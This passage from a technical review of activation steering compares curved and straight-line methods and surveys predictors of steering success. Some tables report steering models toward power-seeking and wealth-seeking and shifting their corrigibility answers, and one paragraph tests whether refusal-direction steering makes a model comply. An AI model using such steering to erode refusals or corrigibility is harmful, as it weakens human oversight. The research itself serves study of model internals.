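2. **Behaviour curve.** They recorded the model's probabilities for the possible answers, plus one "other" category, and averaged these for each correct answer. Taking square roots of the probabilities makes straight-line distance proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They then drew a second spline through the results.
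3. **Steering.** For each pair of answers, they placed 50 points between the two averages, either along the activation curve or along a straight line. They inserted each point into 16 prompts and let the model continue.
4. **Scoring.** They added up how far the resulting probabilities strayed from the behaviour curve. A low total means that the model's outputs stayed close to those it gives without steering.

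Distances along the activation curve matched distances along the behaviour curve better than straight-line distances did, and steering along the curve strayed less:

| Task | Correlation with behaviour, along the curve | Correlation with behaviour, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
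| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far as the curved one. Probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast on surfaces. They gave the model long random walks on a 5 × 5 grid with an arbitrary word assigned to each position, and the model's activations came to reflect the grid's layout. Moving along the fitted surface in one grid direction changed the predicted position in that direction and left its position in the other direction nearly unchanged. Straight-line steering again made the predicted position jump between the endpoints.

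The two paths start and end at the averages for the same two answers, so the gain is at the points in between. A researcher who just wants the model to say "Thursday" needs only the endpoint. Ordinary steering adds a vector to the existing activation, whereas both methods here overwrite some or all of it. Steering along the curve replaces only the 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight path replaces all 4,096 numbers. Some of the 2.8-fold difference may therefore come from how much of the activation is replaced, not from the shape of the path.

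A reverse test avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a straight path and adjusted it until the model's outputs followed the behaviour curve. The adjusted paths lay closer to the activation curve than straight lines did. Their R² was 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for straight lines. This is good evidence that orderly changes in the answer require a curved path at layer 28. However, the curve at that layer may reflect the answer the model is about to give more than the stored concept.

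### A video model with a folded curve

The largest gap between the two distances came from a small video model that Wurgaft and colleagues trained on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must build up speed to escape a valley. The model predicts the next frame from the previous frame and the driver's action. Its image encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and these activations lie on a curve that follows the car's position.

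Arc lengths on the activation curve correlated with arc lengths on the behaviour curve at 0.99, but straight-line distances between activations correlated with them at only 0.06. The activation curve folds back on itself, so the wall at one end of the track and the goal near the other end have similar activations.

The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers computed "behaviour" from the activations rather than from the model's output. They calculated a probability for each position from the distance between the activation and the typical activation for that position. Both curves therefore come from the same activations and would probably agree whatever the model did with them. The predicted frames are better evidence. Along the straight path, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination, while along the curve it moved smoothly up the hill.

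A linear probe on the same encoder explained about 95% of the variance in the car's position, so the 0.06 is not evidence that linear tools in general will fail.

### Learning the path from the model's outputs

Fitting a spline requires labelled averages and a known order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs neither, although the researcher must still list the possible answers. An encoder is trained to turn each activation into a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the model's output probabilities for the two prompts. If J is the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix JᵀJ + εI defines a distance between nearby activations, where the small term εI gives some length to directions that don't change the code. This distance approximates the output-based metric described earlier, without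 differentiating through the rest of the model. An optimiser then looks for the shortest path under it.

Oozeer and colleagues tested the method on the same four tasks in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Lower straying scores are better, and their scale differs from that of the previous table:

| Task | Straying, straight line | Straying, labelled curve | Straying, learned metric | Final probability of target, straight line or labelled curve | Final probability of target, learned metric |
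|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

The learned metric gave the smallest straying score for weekdays and months but the largest for letters and ages. It always gave the target the highest final probability.

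The comparison between the straight line and the labelled curve is more relevant to the 2.8-fold gain. Both edited only the 64 principal components this time, and the curve had no consistent advantage. It was slightly better on weekdays and letters and slightly worse on months and ages. The weekday result is weak evidence, because the edits were so weak that a weekday was the model's top prediction at only 4 to 5% of the points. On months, the curve did no better even though the edits were strong enough that the target was always the top prediction at the end of the path.

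The edit rule also explains the learned path's higher final probabilities. The straight line and the labelled curve end at the same point, so their final probabilities are identical regardless of route. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the learned path, by contrast, replaces all 4,096 numbers. When they trained 22 encoder variants on the 64 components alone, none steered noticeably better than the straight line.

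The experiments lack a control in which a straight path replaces all 4,096 numbers, so it is unclear how much the learned metric contributes. For weekdays, the learned path differed from the path under the exact output-based metric by 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The researchers take this as evidence that the encoder is a good substitute, but two nearly straight paths would also agree that closely. For ages, the learned path passed through 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the labelled curve.

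### When straight-line steering widens a distribution

*The Shape of Beliefs* describes a side effect of straight-line steering that researchers would miss if they checked only the target. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. They separately averaged the last-layer activations for lists with means of 300 and 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. To steer the model toward a mean of 500, they added half the difference between the two averages to the activations for 300.

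The steered predictions reached a mean of 500 but were much wider than intended. Following a spline through the activations for intermediate means instead kept the width close to 100. Steering along the difference between two probes' weights also changed the width. Moving gradually through the weights of many probes kept the width steady only between means of about 300 and 500. Yet the linear probes decoded the mean well, with accuracies from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last.

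Curvature alone does not account for the widening. If the output layer acted linearly on these activations, the halfway point would average the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities, apart from a constant. For two normal distributions, this means averaging two squares:

½(x − 300)² + ½(x − 700)² = (x − 500)² + 40,000.

The result is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original standard deviation of 100. Any bend in the activations would then lie in directions that do not affect the output. A curvature measure would give a false alarm, because whether a bend is harmful cannot be determined from the geometry of the activations alone. The actual widening must come from a departure from this ideal case, possibly because of the normalisation step before the output layer or because the model gives distant numbers more probability than a normal distribution does.

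The model also makes wide predictions without steering. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean followed quickly, but the predictions became wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the model leaves the fixed-width curve on its own when it moves between the two means. A wide distribution counts as a steering failure only if the researcher wanted to keep the width fixed.

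### How Curveball steering works

The concepts so far have an obvious order or layout. Raval and colleagues designed Curveball for concepts such as power-seeking, where no one knows the shape in advance. It relies on kernel PCA, which applies PCA after adding products of the original coordinates. Raval and colleagues use the polynomial kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p

with p = 2 or 3. For p = 2, this is the dot product of two longer vectors that contain the original coordinates and all their pairwise products. A straight step in this larger space can correspond to a bent path among the activations. The method works as follows:

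1. Collect activations with and without the behaviour, subtract their mean and apply kernel PCA, keeping 20 components.
2. Average the 20 coordinates for each class. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the steering direction ẑ.
3. For each new token, compute the activation's coordinates z and move them to z + αẑ.
4. Find an activation whose coordinates are approximately z + αẑ. An exact solution usually does not exist, so this step relies on an estimate from the training activations.
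5. Add back the part of the original activation that the 20 components could not reproduce.

With p = 1, the method reduces to steering within ordinary principal components. With p = 2 or 3, the same step in the 20 coordinates can move each activation a different distance and in a different direction. Each generated token requires a comparison with all the stored training activations, so the method is slower than adding a vector.

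### Curveball on artificial spheres

Raval and colleagues first tested both methods on patches of artificial spheres in a 512-dimensional space, varying a curvature parameter κ from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength α from 0 to 20. They measured each steered point's distance from the centre of the target class and from its nearest neighbours in the training data.

Linear steering and Curveball performed similarly below κ = 2. Beyond about κ = 8, linear steering pushed points far from the data, while Curveball remained stable. Above κ = 10, Curveball's steered points were about three times closer to the training data than linear steering's. Curveball's points were at least as close to the target as linear steering's in 72.9% of the conditions.

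These results fit the idea that curvature harms linear steering, but the test also changes the size of the sphere. Its radius is 10/κ, so it shrinks from 100 to 0.5 as κ rises from 0.1 to 20. Relative to the radius, a linear step with α = 20 becomes 200 times longer. Linear steering would also overshoot on a flat patch that shrank by the same factor. Curveball had an advantage because step 4 used a weighted average of training points in this experiment, so it could not leave the region they span. A fairer test would set α in proportion to the radius and add flat patches of matching size. The threshold of 8 depends on the units and step length used here, so it does not carry over to other data where these are different.

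### Curveball on language models

The tests on language models covered eight concepts in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. Four concepts are behaviours, scored by the percentage-point rise in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour in a two-option question. The other four are traits of free-form answers, scored by the rise in another language model's rating on a 100-point scale.

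| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

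In Llama, Curveball and linear steering each won on four concepts. Curveball's largest win was on power-seeking (47 against 16). Linear steering won by a wider margin on rudeness (85.7 against 26.1) and also won clearly on humour (54.9 against 28.2). In Phi, Curveball won on six concepts, tied on excitement and lost on humour.

The format of the test may matter as much as the concept. At the same layer, linear vectors raised Phi's results on two-option questions by only 0.6 to 2.9 points, but raised its trait scores by 61 to 90 points. The two groups of concepts may differ in curvature, but they also differ in their prompts, training examples and scoring.

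Curveball's wins might also be due to separate clusters in the activations. Raval and colleagues divided the activations without the corrigible answer into clusters and computed a linear vector for each. These vectors pointed in quite different directions from the vector for the whole dataset. If the data consist of several flat clusters, a separate linear vector for each might work as well as a curved method, but Raval and colleagues compared Curveball only with a single vector.

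### Changes in the length of the activation

Steering can also fail because it makes an activation too long or too short. Transformers normalise activations, so later layers respond largely to an activation's direction. The longer an activation is, the less a fixed vector turns it. *Angular Steering* (2025) points out that activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a strength tuned at one layer may be wrong at another. It argues for rotating activations instead of adding to them.

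Suppose that an activation has length r and is perpendicular to the concept direction s, which has length 1. Adding αs gives it a cosine with s of

α / √(r² + α²).

With r = 10, a strength of α = 9.8 gives a cosine of 0.70 and makes the activation 40% longer. With r = 20, the same strength gives a cosine of only 0.44. The same vector therefore affects two tokens with different r differently, even in a flat space.

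*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the effects of direction and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets. Linear probes on activations scaled to length 1 did almost as well as probes on the original activations, while probes that used only the length stayed near chance. The information about these concepts is therefore mostly in the direction.

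To test steering, they replaced each activation with

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v),

where v is the direction, perpendicular to s, in which the rest of the original activation points. The parameter γ sets the cosine with the concept direction, and β multiplies the length. At γ = 0.7, increasing β had little effect on the target behaviour but made the model much more fluent. Perplexity on ordinary text fell by a factor of up to 1.8, and of the values tested, from 0.9 to 1.2, β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every evaluation.

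Broken text after strong steering is weak evidence of curvature, because changing the length alone can reduce the damage. On the weekday circle, an overshoot to a radius of 1.50 might do less harm than a rotation that stays on the circle. Curveball changes the length and direction of each activation, so comparing it with linear steering at the same final cosine and length would show more clearly what the curved path adds.

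### Overlapping concepts and the cylindrical hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, in which every concept is represented by a straight direction. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular directions, so a model with more concepts than that must let some of them overlap. Steering one concept then also affects those it overlaps with.

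Each prompt has its own axis, which runs from the prompt's activation to an activation that produces fluent text with the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely points exactly along this axis. Its off-axis component can strengthen the target concept or competing concepts, depending on its direction. The off-axis directions that strengthen the target are called "sensitive sectors", and they differ from prompt to prompt.

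Gao and colleagues argue that researchers can predict the size of the off-axis part but not its effect. For example, a difference of (1, 0) between two activations could be the sum of (0.5, 0.5) from the target concept and (0.5, −0.5) from another concept, or the reverse. An upward push would strengthen the target concept in the first case and the other concept in the second, although the observed difference is the same. Even predicting the size requires an activation that already expresses the concept for the same prompt, which a researcher may not have before steering.

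The experiments covered 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. Around each prompt, some off-axis pushes made the concept appear quickly and others delayed it, depending on their direction. In a talk on the same work, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) adds that larger off-axis pushes made both the concept and broken text appear earlier. Pushing only along the axis gave the most stable output.

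Under this hypothesis, a vector can work on one prompt and fail on another even when the distortion ratio is exactly 1. Prompt-dependent results don't imply that concepts overlap, however, because the weekday circle can produce them without any overlap. For example, adding v takes Wednesday to Thursday but Monday to Wednesday. A researcher could distinguish the explanations by steering many prompts about each day. If the circle is responsible, results should vary mainly between starting days. If other concepts are responsible, results should also vary among prompts with the same starting day. If the length of the steered activations is responsible, rescaling them should remove much of the variation.

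### Does the measured geometry predict the failures?

Curved paths can steer better on concepts already known to be curved. The reverse test on weekdays and ages, the smooth video frames and the steady width of the number predictions all support this, even if the 2.8-fold gain partly reflects unequal edits. But in each case, the researchers knew the order of the values before they steered. These results don't show that a ratio measured on a new concept predicts whether a linear vector will fail. To test that, researchers would need to measure the ratio and the steering result for each of many concepts.

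The Curveball results do not provide such a test. Raval and colleagues plot distortion ratios for the four behaviours but give none for humour or rudeness, where linear steering had its largest wins in Llama. With only four concepts, a perfect ranking would occur by chance once in 24 tries. The published ratio also mixes two units of length. The concept alone cannot determine the outcome, since on corrigibility linear steering won by 4 points in Llama and Curveball won by 91 in Phi.

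The four tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues studied allow a rough check of a related measure. If a mismatch between straight-line distance and behaviour predicted the benefit of a curved path, ages should gain the most, since their straight-line correlation was lowest, at 0.36. In fact, they gained the least:

| Task | Straight-line correlation with behaviour | Straying on the straight path divided by straying on the curve |
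|---|---|---|
| Ages | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Months | 0.53 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| Weekdays | 0.89 | 2.7 |

The rank correlation between the mismatch and the gain is −0.2, which doesn't support a relationship between them. There could still be one, since the comparison covers only four tasks with similar gains.

Another measure, the correlation between two distances, looks more promising. Raval and colleagues calculated how far Curveball moves each activation and how far that activation is from its paired example with the target behaviour. They suggest that Curveball is likely to do better when the two distances rise together. In Llama, their rank correlation was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, the three concepts with Curveball's largest wins. It was between −0.01 and 0.15 for the four traits, and −0.42 for corrigibility.

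Across all eight concepts, these values have a rank correlation of 0.67 with Curveball's advantage over linear steering in Llama, if percentage points and judge points are treated as comparable. With so few concepts, that correlation falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The check requires fitting Curveball but not generating text, so a researcher could run it before steering. However, Raval and colleagues proposed it after seeing the steering results, and it measures how well Curveball's step lengths fit the data, a fit that does not necessarily depend on curvature.

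## Simpler predictors of steering success

Several measures that require little compute predict steering success without describing the shape of a concept. Most use only the model's output layer or the activations that a researcher already needs to build the steering vector. A measure from manifold learning is worth computing here only if it predicts steering success better than these do.

### Agreement among paired differences

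A steering vector is an average of many differences between activations, and it represents them well only if they point in similar directions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether this similarity predicts steering success. They used 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each question, they recorded the activation of Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 twice, once after the answer that shows the behaviour and once after the other answer. If Δᵢ is the difference between the two activations for question i, the steering vector v is the mean of all the Δᵢ, and the agreement is

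mean of cos(Δᵢ, v).

The agreement is 1 if all the differences point the same way. Braun and colleagues computed each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They measured how much it raised the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour, relative to the other answer. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer reversals, which are questions where steering pushed the model towards the other answer. Reversals made up about a third of all cases, and between 3% and 50% for individual datasets.

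Their second predictor is how well the two classes separate along the line between their means. After projecting all activations onto v, they computed

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((σ₁² + σ₀²)/2),

where m and σ² are the mean and variance of each class's projections. This is close to the class separation that predicted probe performance in Hai and Li's experiments. Again, higher values went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

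Agreement is linked to effect size partly because higher agreement makes v longer. The length of v is roughly the typical length of the differences multiplied by their agreement. If the individual differences are equally long, the vector from a dataset with an agreement of 0.8 moves activations twice as far as the vector from one with an agreement of 0.4, at the same steering strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, found that the differences were also longer in the more steerable datasets. The reversals are better evidence for the predictor, because a longer vector does not by itself change which answer the model moves towards.

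The thesis also found that putting an instruction or worked examples before each question raised agreement, probably because the added text contributes a similar difference to every pair. But none of the seven prompt formats steered clearly better than the others. Vectors from different formats had cosines as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Agreement can therefore rank datasets that use the same prompt format, but rewording the prompts to raise it is unlikely to improve steering.

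Braun also projected the activations onto directions learned by two kinds of linear classifier. The classes stayed apart along these directions even in the least steerable datasets, but this doesn't show that the behaviour is readable but not steerable, because the classifiers were trained on the same 1,000 activations. A flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels, so only new activations could show whether the behaviour is readable.

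### What low agreement means

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable because a single vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. Low agreement fits that explanation, but it also has other causes. On the ideal weekday circle, the differences between Thursday and each of the other six days have cosines of 0.43, 0.78 and 0.98 with the steering vector, each occurring twice. Their mean is 0.73. Concepts with no curvature can have the same agreement:

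| Cause | An example with an agreement of 0.73 |
|---|---|
| Curvature | Steering from the other six weekdays to Thursday |
| Noise | One true direction, plus random noise 0.94 times as long as the true difference |
| Mixed subtypes | Two equally common subtypes, with straight directions 86° apart |
| Poor dataset | One true direction, with 13.5% of the pairs labelled the wrong way round |

These causes affect steering differently. With 250 pairs, the noise mostly averages out and turns the vector by only about 3°. The wrong labels make the vector 27% shorter but leave its direction unchanged. With two subtypes, the vector is 43° away from the right direction for each, and more data would not reduce that error.

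High agreement doesn't rule out curvature either. If every pair consists of Monday and Thursday, all the differences are identical, so the agreement is 1 even though the distortion ratio between the two days is 1.335.

Artificial data confirm that agreement can vary without curvature. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* describes simulations in which every concept is a straight direction and other features add interference. Agreement there had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction, so low agreement was a sign of a poorly estimated direction.

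### Agreement against two manifold measures

The same study compared these predictors with manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. It covered 38 datasets on personality traits, truthfulness and safety. The researchers also tested a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of class 1 + total variance of class 0),

which is similar to d′ but counts the variance in all directions, not just along v. They estimated intrinsic dimension by applying TwoNN to the paired differences. The table gives rank correlations with steerability:

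| Measure | Range over the six models | All models, layer effects removed | All models, dataset effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Agreement | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.08 to 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

Removing layer effects tests whether a measure predicts which datasets are easier to steer, and removing dataset effects tests whether it predicts which layers are better for steering. Manifold capacity was almost as good as the simple measures at comparing datasets but clearly worse at comparing layers. Intrinsic dimension was of little use for either. Its linear correlation with steerability was positive for the truthfulness and safety datasets but negative for the personality datasets.

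The simple measures again have an arithmetic advantage because the researchers did not give all steering vectors the same length. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on the personality datasets the full signal-to-noise ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone, except in one model. The comparison leaves out distortion ratios and extrinsic curvature, so it does not show that the simple measures would predict better than every geometric measure.

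### Agreement as a guide to layers

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, used agreement to decide which layers to try. They studied 20 traits, such as humour, flattery and constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each trait, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer, which gave 500 differences per layer. Their "prompt-boundary alignment" is the average cosine between pairs of these differences. It is roughly the square of Braun's agreement, so an agreement of 0.73 corresponds to an alignment of 0.53.

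An automatic search then tried combinations of layer and steering strength, and another language model scored the answers for the trait and for coherence. The search needed an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of its best score when it could use every layer, and 8.2 when it was limited to the 15 layers with the highest alignment. This limit changed the best score by an average of 0.16 points out of 100, but it noticeably harmed steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and trait, by up to 10.8 points.

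The nearly unchanged best score is better evidence that alignment picks the right layers than the shorter search is, because any restriction would shorten the search. Searching 15 random or middle layers instead would show how much alignment adds.

Robertson and colleagues also tried to separate two sources of low alignment. The five instruction pairs may give different directions for the same question, or they may give similar directions for each question while the direction changes from one question to the next. Their "granularity" is the average cosine between differences for the same question, divided by the average cosine over all pairs of differences. Independent noise lowers both averages by about the same factor, so it largely cancels. Traits with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (r = −0.46) and need more trials (r = 0.44), so granularity accounts for about a fifth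 of the variation in each.

A curve would produce such rotation if different questions started at different points on it. On the weekday circle, steering towards Thursday from the other six days gives a granularity of about 1.9. The 20 traits in Gemma 3 27B had values between 0.73 and 1.18, so their directions seem to rotate far less. The comparison is rough because all questions share the same instructions, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Separate subtypes would also raise the ratio, so a high value would not prove curvature.

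### Applying the output matrix to earlier layers

Agreement measures whether a steering direction is consistent, but not whether the rest of the model responds to it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, addresses this with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier activation. For each layer, Billa computes

A_lin = the share of prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score.

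Each prompt must have a single-token answer, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". Chance performance is close to zero because the correct answer is only one token in the whole vocabulary.

A_lin should predict steering because, close to the output, adding a vector changes the model's scores by roughly the output matrix times that vector. If this product favours the target token, steering should work. In Gemma-2-2B, the vector for continents ranked the target token third in a vocabulary of about 256,000. The vector for odd and even numbers ranked its target around 15,000th, and adding it had almost no effect.

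To compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 "controlled families", each with two possible answers (such as "Europe" and "Asia"), about 22 items per answer and four prompt templates. Billa measured the steering effect as the largest rise in the target token's probability at any layer. Over 23 or 24 usable families, the rank correlation between peak A_lin and this effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

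A_lin is part of what Billa calls the Linear Accessibility Profile. The profile also includes the accuracy of a small neural network that adjusts the activation before the output matrix reads it. Together, the two accuracies define three regimes:

| Regime | Small network | Output matrix alone | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low accuracy | Low accuracy | The layer does not yet represent the concept, so no steering method works |
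| 2 | High accuracy | Low accuracy | A difference of means fails, but another method might work |
| 3 | High accuracy | High accuracy | A difference of means works |

For a quick decision, Billa recommends not steering if peak A_lin is below 0.05 and treating steering as viable if it is above 0.1. The lower threshold worked well in Gemma-2-2B, where none of the eight tested families below it gained more than 0.008 in probability. The upper threshold was less reliable, since the 12 families above it gained between 0.006 and 0.198, and only five gained more than 0.1.

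### How much of the correlation is informative

Some of the correlation between A_lin and steering comes from concepts for which both are close to zero. Among families with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlation stayed at 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but fell to 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B. These last two correlations, based on only 9 and 12 families, are not statistically significant. In the paper's text, the gender intervention fails with a gain of 0.012, but the table lists 0.151. Recalculating the correlation gives the published 0.52 only with the table's figure.

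Depth is another complication, because both A_lin and steering effects increase towards the output. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa compared them at every layer for five other families: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies. Across all combinations of family and layer, the rank correlation was 0.78. After controlling for layer number, a linear correlation of 0.51 remained. Choosing the layer with the highest A_lin, excluding the last layer, gave at least 99.6% of the best possible steering effect. Always steering at the second-to-last layer, which requires no measurement, did nearly as well, giving between 79% and 100%.

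A more serious limit is that the correlation between A_lin and steering fell to 0.18, which is not distinguishable from zero, when Billa compared steerability across those five families. The families differ in their number of possible answers and in prompt format. Someone with a new concept will usually have prompts that differ in structure from earlier ones, so they cannot count on a correlation of 0.86 or on the same thresholds.

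A_lin also depends heavily on whether the model knows the answer. In the five families, it was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly and at most 0.17 on the others. The unsteered model's accuracy, which can be measured without access to activations, is therefore another baseline to beat.

### Readable but not steerable

The most important result for geometric diagnostics is Billa's finding that steering at early layers of Gemma-2-2B had no effect, even though linear probes were over 93% accurate at every layer for all five families. For sequences such as "January, February, March,", steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

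This failure may occur only because later layers don't use the direction that the probe found, so it isn't evidence of curvature. Suppose that a layer contains two copies of the weekday circle in perpendicular planes, and that later layers use only the second copy. Probes work equally well on both copies, and the distortion ratios, local dimensions and curvatures are identical, but only the second copy can be used for steering. No measure of the shape of that layer's activations could distinguish the copies, but an output-based metric could, because it would assign a length of zero to movement in the unused plane.

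The 93% figure is weaker than it looks. The probe apparently had to distinguish prompts with the target answer from all the others, and the two groups were very unequal. For sequences, 10 prompts had the target answer "November" and 423 did not, so always guessing "not November" would be right 98% of the time. Always guessing that the answer was not the target would be right 90% of the time for geography and 88% for arithmetic. A probe could also have used the form of the question. For example, the geography target was "Spanish", which can only answer questions about languages.

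A smaller test on refusal, with 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, supports the same conclusion. In the first three layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the two groups were 65 to 88% separable along the refusal direction, but steering in those layers did not make the model comply.

The evidence does not establish that concepts in regime 2 are "nonlinearly encoded", as Billa describes them. The small network can succeed by undoing a bend in the representation or by rotating a straight direction into one that the output matrix reads, which requires no nonlinearity. If the probe results hold up on balanced data, they favour the rotation explanation.

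Training a purely linear map on the same prompts would help decide between them. The closest existing test is the tuned lens, which applies a learned linear map and a constant shift before the output matrix. At layer 22, it raised accuracy on geography from 0.26 to 0.70, so much of the missing information there was encoded linearly. It did not close the gap at earlier layers, and Billa takes this as confirmation of nonlinear encoding. However, the tuned lens was fitted to general web text, so a linear map trained on the concept itself might do better. Until someone tries that, "not aligned with the output" is a more accurate label than "nonlinear encoding".

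Steering can also work without alignment, as the tasks in *Steerable but Not Decodable* show. Refusal has no single correct token, so instead of A_lin, Billa measured how separable the two groups of prompts were. Steering worked from the middle layer onwards. A_lin is therefore most convincing for one-word answers and layers close to the output.

### Prediction after a few steered tokens

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predict whether a particular steering attempt will succeed, given the prompt, concept and steering strength. They generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the text no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise.

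Their predictor needs a short trial. The steered model writes six tokens, and the unsteered model then processes the same text. If h̃ and h are the activations with and without steering, one of the main quantities is

cos(h̃ − h, v),

which measures how closely the change still follows the steering vector at later layers and tokens. A set of decision trees combines such quantities into a prediction of one of the three labels.

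The macro-F1 score weights the three labels equally and is 1 for perfect prediction. For difference-of-means vectors, it was about 0.80 on new prompts for concepts in the training data and 0.69 to 0.72 on 30 new concepts. Using only the vector's length and the steering strength gave 0.52 to 0.64 on the new concepts, so the activations add useful information.

The predictor can also speed up the search for a good steering strength. Trying up to 20 strengths in the predictor's order found a successful one 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. A simpler search, which increased the strength until steering succeeded, needed about 2.5 times as many tokens as the predictor-guided search.

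Because the trial passes through the later layers, it can detect a direction that those layers ignore. But the researcher has to steer the model first, so the trial is not strictly a diagnostic. Building the predictor also takes a lot of compute. Generating the training data for one model and one steering method took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs.

### Side effects of sparse-autoencoder features

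Steering can also succeed but have side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) studies this for sparse autoencoder features. Sparse autoencoders are networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers can steer with any one of those directions.

Duan measures two kinds of side effect. "Stability" is the average cosine between a feature's effect on the output scores in each context and its mean effect. "Collateral" is the number of other features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05. In the screening test, this number is divided by the size of the effect on the output. The predictors are properties of the feature before steering, such as how closely its direction resembles others in the dictionary, how often it is active alongside them, and how strongly the output matrix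 responds to it.

The tests used 300 features in each of four models. On features not used for fitting, the predictions had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with stability and 0.38 to 0.63 with the raw number of disturbed features. Averaged over all measures of side effects, they improved on predictions from a feature's frequency by 0.19 to 0.45. The best single predictor differed between models. Similarity to other directions was best in GPT-2 Small, while the response of the output matrix was best for collateral in Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B.

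Choosing features by these predictions gave modest improvements in new contexts. In GPT-2 Small, features predicted to be clean were more stable than those predicted to be messy (0.61 vs. 0.54) and had less collateral. In Llama-3.1-8B, collateral was 26% lower, but stability did not improve significantly. These results concern how cleanly a feature steers, not whether it produces the behaviour a researcher wants.

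### Inputs and costs

Agreement, separation and alignment reuse activations a researcher has to collect anyway to build a steering vector. A distortion ratio with flat controls cannot take less work to compute, so to be useful it would have to predict something these measures don't.

| Measure | Inputs | Extra cost | What it predicts | Needs concept labels? | Needs trial steering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
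| Agreement, d′ and signal-to-noise ratio | Activations with and without the behaviour; agreement needs matched pairs | Almost none | Which behaviours respond to steering and, less reliably, at which layers | Yes | No |
| Prompt-boundary alignment | Paired activations at the end of the prompt, at every layer | Almost none | Which layers to search | Yes | No |
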